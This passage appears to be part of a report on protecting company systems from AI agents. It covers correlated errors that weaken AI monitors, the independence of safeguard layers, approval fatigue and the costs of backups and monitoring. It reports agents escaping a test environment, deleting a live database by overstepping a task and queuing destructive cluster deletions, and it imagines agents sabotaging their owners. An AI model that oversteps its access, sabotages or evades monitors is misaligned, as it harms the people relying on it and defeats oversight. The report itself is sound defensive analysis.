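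Bunn's argument about the traitor among 20 guards doesn't easily apply to AI monitors. It assumes that guards change sides one at a time, whereas 20 monitors built on one model could all fail for the same reason. The benefit of using different models depends on whether they make different mistakes.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of whether models make the same mistakes, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

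After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

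When some models graded others, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the grader's own company. A monitor that checks an agent could make the same kind of error.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

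9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when the expected number for independent judges was less than one. The correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences.

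A test of legal knowledge is less open to that objection. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often outvoted it. Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covered 67 models, found that they did so by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 in subjects such as open-ended math and coding.

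*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) comes closest to the case of a monitor. It measures how often two models accept the same false claim, using 15 models from five families. Most comparisons used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

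Their formula, closely related to Littlewood and Strigini's, helps explain why. Suppose an agent and its monitor each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. That rate rises to 3.3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 4.2% if the correlation is 0.36. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving the monitor's error rate to 5% reduces the joint rate to 2.9%. So a more accurate monitor from the same family can be a better choice than a less accurate one from a rival.

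Individual pairs varied much more than families did. Some pairs shared 0.5% of false claims and others 29%, so a department would learn more by testing the two models it plans to use than by checking who made them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses software built and tested by AI, similarly calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping data and sometimes build on the same base models. It recommends measuring again after every model update.

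### What can a monitor on the same model catch?

A second model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised that to 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from combining different models. Adding a review by a small, cheap model from another company helped no more than adding a second review by Opus 4.6.

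Two answers from one model are usually more alike than answers from two models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this for rough numerical estimates. In four sets of results, the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from two different models. Pairs of models from the same family weren't clearly more alike than other pairs.

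A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may still catch careless mistakes, because it has a different task. The agent may be trying to free up disk space, for example, while the monitor only has to check whether a command would destroy live data. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that models can recognize such a danger when something draws their attention to it.

The same monitor is a much weaker safeguard if the agent is manipulated or hostile, because copies of a model share weaknesses. If training has given the model a harmful aim, the monitor may have it too. The experiments above tested ordinary questions and planted errors, not models trying to deceive each other, so their numbers may be too optimistic here.

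A department's layers of protection are more independent if one of them isn't a language model. A program that queries the storage system to check whether a database is connected to a volume can have bugs, but a persuasive support ticket won't change its result.

### Two readings of the break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got out of OpenAI's isolated test environment through a shared service.

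Some people conclude that containment cannot hold capable models. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent will eventually find a weakness in whatever confines it, and that better models will find weaknesses faster than people can repair them. The agents at OpenAI did find a previously unknown flaw in an environment built by one of the leading AI developers, and an ordinary firm can hardly expect to build a better one.

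*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues instead that containment in this incident was incomplete, with gaps in least privilege, complete mediation and information-flow control. In its view, such gaps don't show that containment is ineffective in general. Some safeguards were also off for the test, and OpenAI reports that the guardrails it uses in production would have identified the activity as unsafe.

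The second reading fits the known facts better, but it is hard to refute, because after any breakout investigators can point to the gap that the agent used and call the containment incomplete. A department needs to find such gaps before an agent does, and this is difficult in a large, general-purpose service that many systems share.

An ordinary firm should do much the same thing under either of the two readings. It should have as few shared services as possible around its agents and, because any single boundary may fail, make sure that an agent that gets past one still can't reach the backups. OpenAI similarly concluded that its controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be "independent of one another".

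### Counting layers

A department can check its own layers for independence by asking what each pair has in common:

| Shared item | Question | Example | A way to separate the layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account | Can one account switch off both? | One administrator sets the gateway's rules and the deletion delay | Give the two jobs to different administrators |
| Credential | Does one password, key or token lead to both? | Two accounts have their passwords in one password manager | Keep one password on paper in a safe |
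| Provider | Could one supplier's mistake or closure remove both? | UniSuper's two copies fell under one subscription | Keep a copy with another provider |
| Software | Could one bug or update disable both? | The live system and its backup run the same storage software | Use a different product for one copy |
| Model | Could the same error or planted text get past both? | The monitor uses the agent's model | Make one layer an ordinary rule |

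The next step is to assume, for each shared item in turn, that it has failed or that the agent controls it, and to cross out every layer that would fail as a result. The number of independent layers is the smallest number of items that must fail before the data is lost.

The company with the database maintenance agent has a gateway that blocks deletions of live volumes, a 14-day delay on deletion, and nightly backups with another provider. One administrator's account controls both the gateway and the delay. Losing the data would take both a compromise of that account and a failure at the backup provider, so the company has two independent layers, although it might have counted three. An AI monitor that the same administrator can switch off would not add another independent layer.

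Suppose the passphrase for approving the early deletion of backups is in the same password manager as the administrator's password. Anyone who opens the password manager can then destroy everything, so an attacker needs to break into only one thing.

People often create such links after the design is finished. Norman observes that the most dedicated workers get around safeguards that slow them down, for example by propping a locked door open with a wastebasket. An administrator who saves every key in one file for convenience likewise undoes the separation between accounts. The department therefore has to repeat the count whenever it changes its accounts, suppliers or models, and should base it on where the credentials actually are.

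## What does the hostile assumption cost, and when does it pay?

Keeping layers separate takes work that most IT departments haven't finished even for ordinary security. In January 2026, the security company CyberArk surveyed 500 US security practitioners about privileged access, the power to change or delete important systems. According to an O'Reilly article, only 1% had fully introduced just-in-time access, which gives someone that power for one job and then removes it. Of those surveyed, 91% said at least half of their privileged access was always on. CyberArk sells products for managing such access, so it benefits from figures like these. Even so, giving an agent credentials that expire when its task ends would be a big project for many departments.

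Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

Tight rules also make agents less useful. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that some companies using the coding tool Cursor had roughly 40% of their agents' actions blocked. Cursor now has a small AI model judge the actions that need a closer look, and about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Because the first figure counts actions and the second counts chats, they don't show exactly how much the change helped.

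Staff may also work around controls they find too slow. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for signing in to online services, describes employees in many industries giving agents their own passwords, tokens and session cookies. The agent's actions then look the same as the employee's in the logs, and the department has no separate account to restrict or cancel. Others may use an unapproved agent, where none of the department's rules apply. A strict control that leads to these workarounds can leave a company less safe than a looser one that staff would have accepted.

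### Approval fatigue

Having a person approve each action needs little new software, but it may be a weak safeguard. Users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts according to an earlier Anthropic post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task instead of a single command, users reject 39% of the plans. They may read plans more carefully, or they may just have more opinions about them.

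In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks actions before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands.

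Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and might have been more careful with their own company's database. But low stakes don't easily explain why they got worse during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

The results also show that a tired approver adds little to an automated check. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of those. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

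Frequent prompts also lead people to switch off permission checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules in effect allow any command. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely.

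### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a year. It makes a destructive mistake once every two years, an outsider hijacks it through prompt injection once every 20 years, and it deliberately sabotages its owner once every 1,000 years. Mistakes here include overstepping a task to get past an obstacle, as the agent at PocketOS did. Each incident costs $200,000 if the agent can reach the backups and $10,000 if it can't.

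All of these numbers are invented, including the costs. Multiplying each rate by the cost of a loss gives the average yearly cost:

| Cause | Losses a year | Backups within reach | Backups out of reach | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes | 0.5 | $100,000 | $5,000 | $95,000 |
| Hijackings | 0.05 | $10,000 | $500 | $9,500 |
| Sabotage | 0.001 | $200 | $10 | $190 |
| Total | 0.551 | $110,200 | $5,510 | $104,690 |

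Separate backups would save about $104,700 a year, or $99,700 if they cost $5,000 a year to run. Of the $104,700, $95,000 comes from reducing losses from mistakes. The savings on hijackings alone would also justify the expense, but the savings on sabotage alone would fall far short of it. The department can therefore make this decision without settling whether its agent might be hostile.

Now suppose that sabotage could also cause a $2 million loss that backups can't undo, for example by publishing customer records. Extra monitoring would prevent it but costs $40,000 a year. The monitoring pays only if sabotage is likelier than

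$40,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 0.02 a year

or once in 50 years. The assumed rate is 0.001, so the monitoring would prevent an average loss of only $2,000 a year. If it caught only half of the attempts, sabotage would have to be likelier than 0.04 a year.

The answer changes if the same monitoring would stop an outsider who hijacked the agent to publish the records. Hijackings happen 0.05 times a year in the example, so if each one would otherwise cause the $2 million loss, the monitoring would prevent an average of $100,000 in losses a year. A department should therefore check what else a safeguard would catch before rejecting it because the agent is unlikely to turn hostile.

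Approvals look expensive in this example when every task needs one. If a person spends one minute on each approval, that takes 167 hours a year, or $10,000 at $60 an hour. Only about one request in 18,000 would be dangerous. With the backups out of reach, the remaining losses average $5,510 a year, and an approver who caught 13.6% of them would save about $750. If the department required approval only for the 200 riskiest actions each year, approvals would take just over three hours, and the approver would have more reason to read each request.

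### Scale, stakes and an unknown rate

If the rates per task stay the same, separate backups pay for themselves once the agent does about 480 tasks a year. A company with a less busy agent would probably want them anyway, because of ransomware and failing disks. Monitoring for sabotage breaks even at 200,000 tasks a year, or at 10,000 if the loss would be $40 million.

However, sabotage may not increase with the number of tasks as mistakes do. If a model has a harmful aim, many of its copies may share it; otherwise, perhaps none will ever commit sabotage. A rate of 0.001 a year might then mean a one-in-1,000 chance that the department is using a model with a harmful aim. More tasks would not raise that chance much, so the size of the possible loss would matter more than the amount of work.

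The sabotage rate is also the number a department is least able to check. By the rule of three from earlier in this report, the department would need about 1.5 million tasks without sabotage to be reasonably confident, from the agent's own record, that the rate is below 0.02 a year. At 10,000 tasks a year, that would take 150 years. Anthropic writes that it doesn't currently see misaligned models pursuing goals of their own in practice, which supports a low rate but isn't an estimate of it.

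Calculating the break-even rate still helps, because it shows which decisions depend on the sabotage rate, which nobody knows. Separate backups would save $104,500 a year even if that rate were zero, but the case for monitoring aimed only at sabotage depends entirely on it.

### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. Let L be the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one, and v the chance that an attempt succeeds with the firm's existing protection. Without new spending, the expected loss is vL. Spending an amount z lowers the chance of success to S(z, v), and each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm's net benefit is

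(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The net benefit of spending on protection is largest when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar. After that, more protection still reduces the risk but costs more than it saves.

In one of their examples, L is $400,000, every attempt succeeds at first, and spending z dollars divides the chance of success by 1 + z/100,000:

| Spending | Expected loss | Total |
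| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $200,000 | $133,333 | $333,333 |

The firm does best by spending $100,000, or 25% of the original expected loss. For two broad families of such functions, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. They also warned that security vendors prefer to talk about the potential loss, which is typically about ten times the expected loss.

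In the invented example, the expected loss with the backups within reach is $110,200, and 37% of that is about $40,500. Separate backups cost $5,000, which is well within that allowance. The monitoring would use nearly all of the allowance, although the sabotage it is meant to stop costs an average of only $2,000 a year.

The 37% ceiling isn't a general law, though. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that meet the model's original conditions but justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. If one condition is relaxed slightly, the justified share can approach 100%. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) cites a 2012 proof by Baryshnikov that the 37% rule holds in general, but that proof must rest on a further assumption that excludes Willemson's cases. His cases involve threats that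 a firm can remove entirely by spending a fixed sum. Taking away an agent's power to delete backups is fairly close to such a case, so the ceiling is a poor reason to reject that measure.

Gordon and Loeb's model also fits a hostile agent badly because it doesn't consider attackers who change their plans in response to new defenses. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains, and finds that the defender may do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss. The original model's spending levels are too low for many levels of vulnerability. It isn't clear that a hostile agent would weigh costs and gains this way, but it could adapt to defenses.

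Gordon and Loeb also left out catastrophic losses, because averages are a poor guide to them. A firm that would go bankrupt after losing $200,000 should be willing to pay more than the average loss to avoid it, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

### Low-risk tasks only?

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Until security practices and standards mature, they say organizations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access.

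The agencies use "unexpectedly" to cover misread instructions, shortcuts, hijacking by outsiders and deception by the agent itself. In one of their scenarios, an organization gives an agent broad write access to install software updates. An insider asks the agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

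Taken literally, limiting agents to low-risk tasks would burden companies more than any other advice in the document. It would rule out the database maintenance agent from the earlier examples, so someone would have to do that work by hand. People make destructive mistakes too, as the engineer at GitLab did, so a company would gain little safety if its staff were as error-prone as the agent. The agencies do suggest checking whether a low-value process could be dropped, which would avoid the risks from both agents and staff.

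The rest of the document suggests a less literal reading. The agencies recommend short-lived credentials for privileged actions and human approval before an agent deletes critical records. An agent with only low-risk tasks would hardly need either. They also describe expanding an agent's access in stages, starting with low-risk tasks. The advice is sensible as a starting point, especially for a company whose backups are still within the agent's reach.

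### Ordinary resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommend many of the same safeguards but are much less worried about hostile AI. They see a limited role for training a model to behave well and for having a person review every action. They argue that reviewing everything removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving actions without really checking them or the company loses out to a less careful competitor. Anthropic's experiment supports the prediction about reviewers.

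They prefer methods between these extremes, such as audits, monitoring, least privilege, reversible actions and automatic cut-offs. They think the main defenses against a misaligned model should lie outside the model, and that many of these defenses will also protect against people who misuse AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They are writing about disasters on the scale of human extinction, not about whether an office agent might sabotage a database. But their criticism of risk estimates also applies to the invented sabotage rate. A sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as in poker. Published incidents provide at least a rough record of agents' mistakes, but there is no comparable record of deliberate sabotage.

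One of their reasons for optimism is less convincing. They expect a system to prove itself in less critical work long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions, so a badly behaved one would fail early. Companies aren't always that careful. PocketOS never decided to let its agent delete the live database, but it left a token where the agent could find it. Employees also skip the trial period when they share their passwords or start sessions with the checks switched off.

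This matters less than it might seem, because the safeguards they recommend also work against a hostile agent. A department that shared their optimism would mainly save money on the few safeguards needed only against hostile agents.

### The case for more autonomy

Gomes and McPeak, who work at Cursor, argue that agents need "a healthy level of autonomy" to be productive. They would let an agent act freely when little is at stake and slow it down when a mistake would be serious. They too regard approval fatigue as a safety problem.

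Anthropic makes a similar case with more data. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). They chose the mode themselves, so they may already have been more productive.

Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, and people may use the two modes for different work, so it doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference.

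The best argument on this side is that, without a classifier, people often wouldn't review commands carefully. If they would approve everything or switch the prompts off, a classifier that blocks most dangerous commands is a clear improvement. It also rarely blocks harmless actions. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions by agents at Anthropic, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

But it also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Kai, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams.

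The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about everyday work. The agencies would accept lower efficiency until the technology matures, while Cursor and Anthropic, which sell agents, want to remove the friction now. The companies have the better argument for an agent that can only change files in a project with a separate backup, because a mistake does little damage and people learn to ignore constant approval prompts.

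### A small firm, a hospital and an AI laboratory

The same safeguard can be a bargain for one organization and a waste of money for another. Much depends on what the agent can reach, what staff can undo and how much text from outsiders it reads:

| | Small firm | Hospital | AI laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | Email, accounts and customer records | Patient records, appointments and prescriptions | Source code, computing clusters and safeguards for future models |
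| Reversibility | Good for files, poor for payments and emails | Good for most records, poor for treatment already given | Good for most code, poor for a stolen model or an unnoticed flaw |
| Outside text | Customers' emails and suppliers' invoices | Referral letters and patients' messages | Software packages and web pages |

A small firm usually gets the most from separate backups and a limit on payments. It has few tasks to spread the cost of monitoring across, and perhaps nobody to read the alerts. It could still be right to spend more on backups than averages alone would justify, because one bad loss might put it out of business.

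A hospital's own accounts understate the potential harm, since patients bear much of it. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* describes an extension of Gordon and Loeb's model that also counts losses to others, which raises sensible security spending by up to 37% of those losses. If patients' expected losses were $300,000 a year, for example, the hospital's spending limit would rise by up to about $110,000. The hospital may also have weak defenses to begin with, since Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* names hospitals among the organizations whose systems are under-defended.

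How easily an agent's actions can be undone also varies within a hospital. An agent that drafts appointment letters could work fairly freely if someone checks a sample of the letters before they go out. An agent that can change a prescription needs a check before the change takes effect, because restoring the record later wouldn't help a patient who had already taken the wrong dose.

AI laboratories have the strongest reason to guard against deliberate sabotage, because they run agents on a huge scale and a flaw hidden in a safeguard could affect every later model that relies on it. Their agents can also do a lot of damage by accident. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop programs across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software, and queued deletions that would have brought down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A classifier flagged the commands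 before they ran.

At the invented rate of one act of sabotage per 10 million tasks, a laboratory whose agents did a million tasks a year could expect 0.1 acts of sabotage a year. With $2 million at stake each time, monitoring that prevented them would be worth up to $200,000 a year, five times its $40,000 price in the example. The small firm would pay the same price to avoid an average loss of $2,000.
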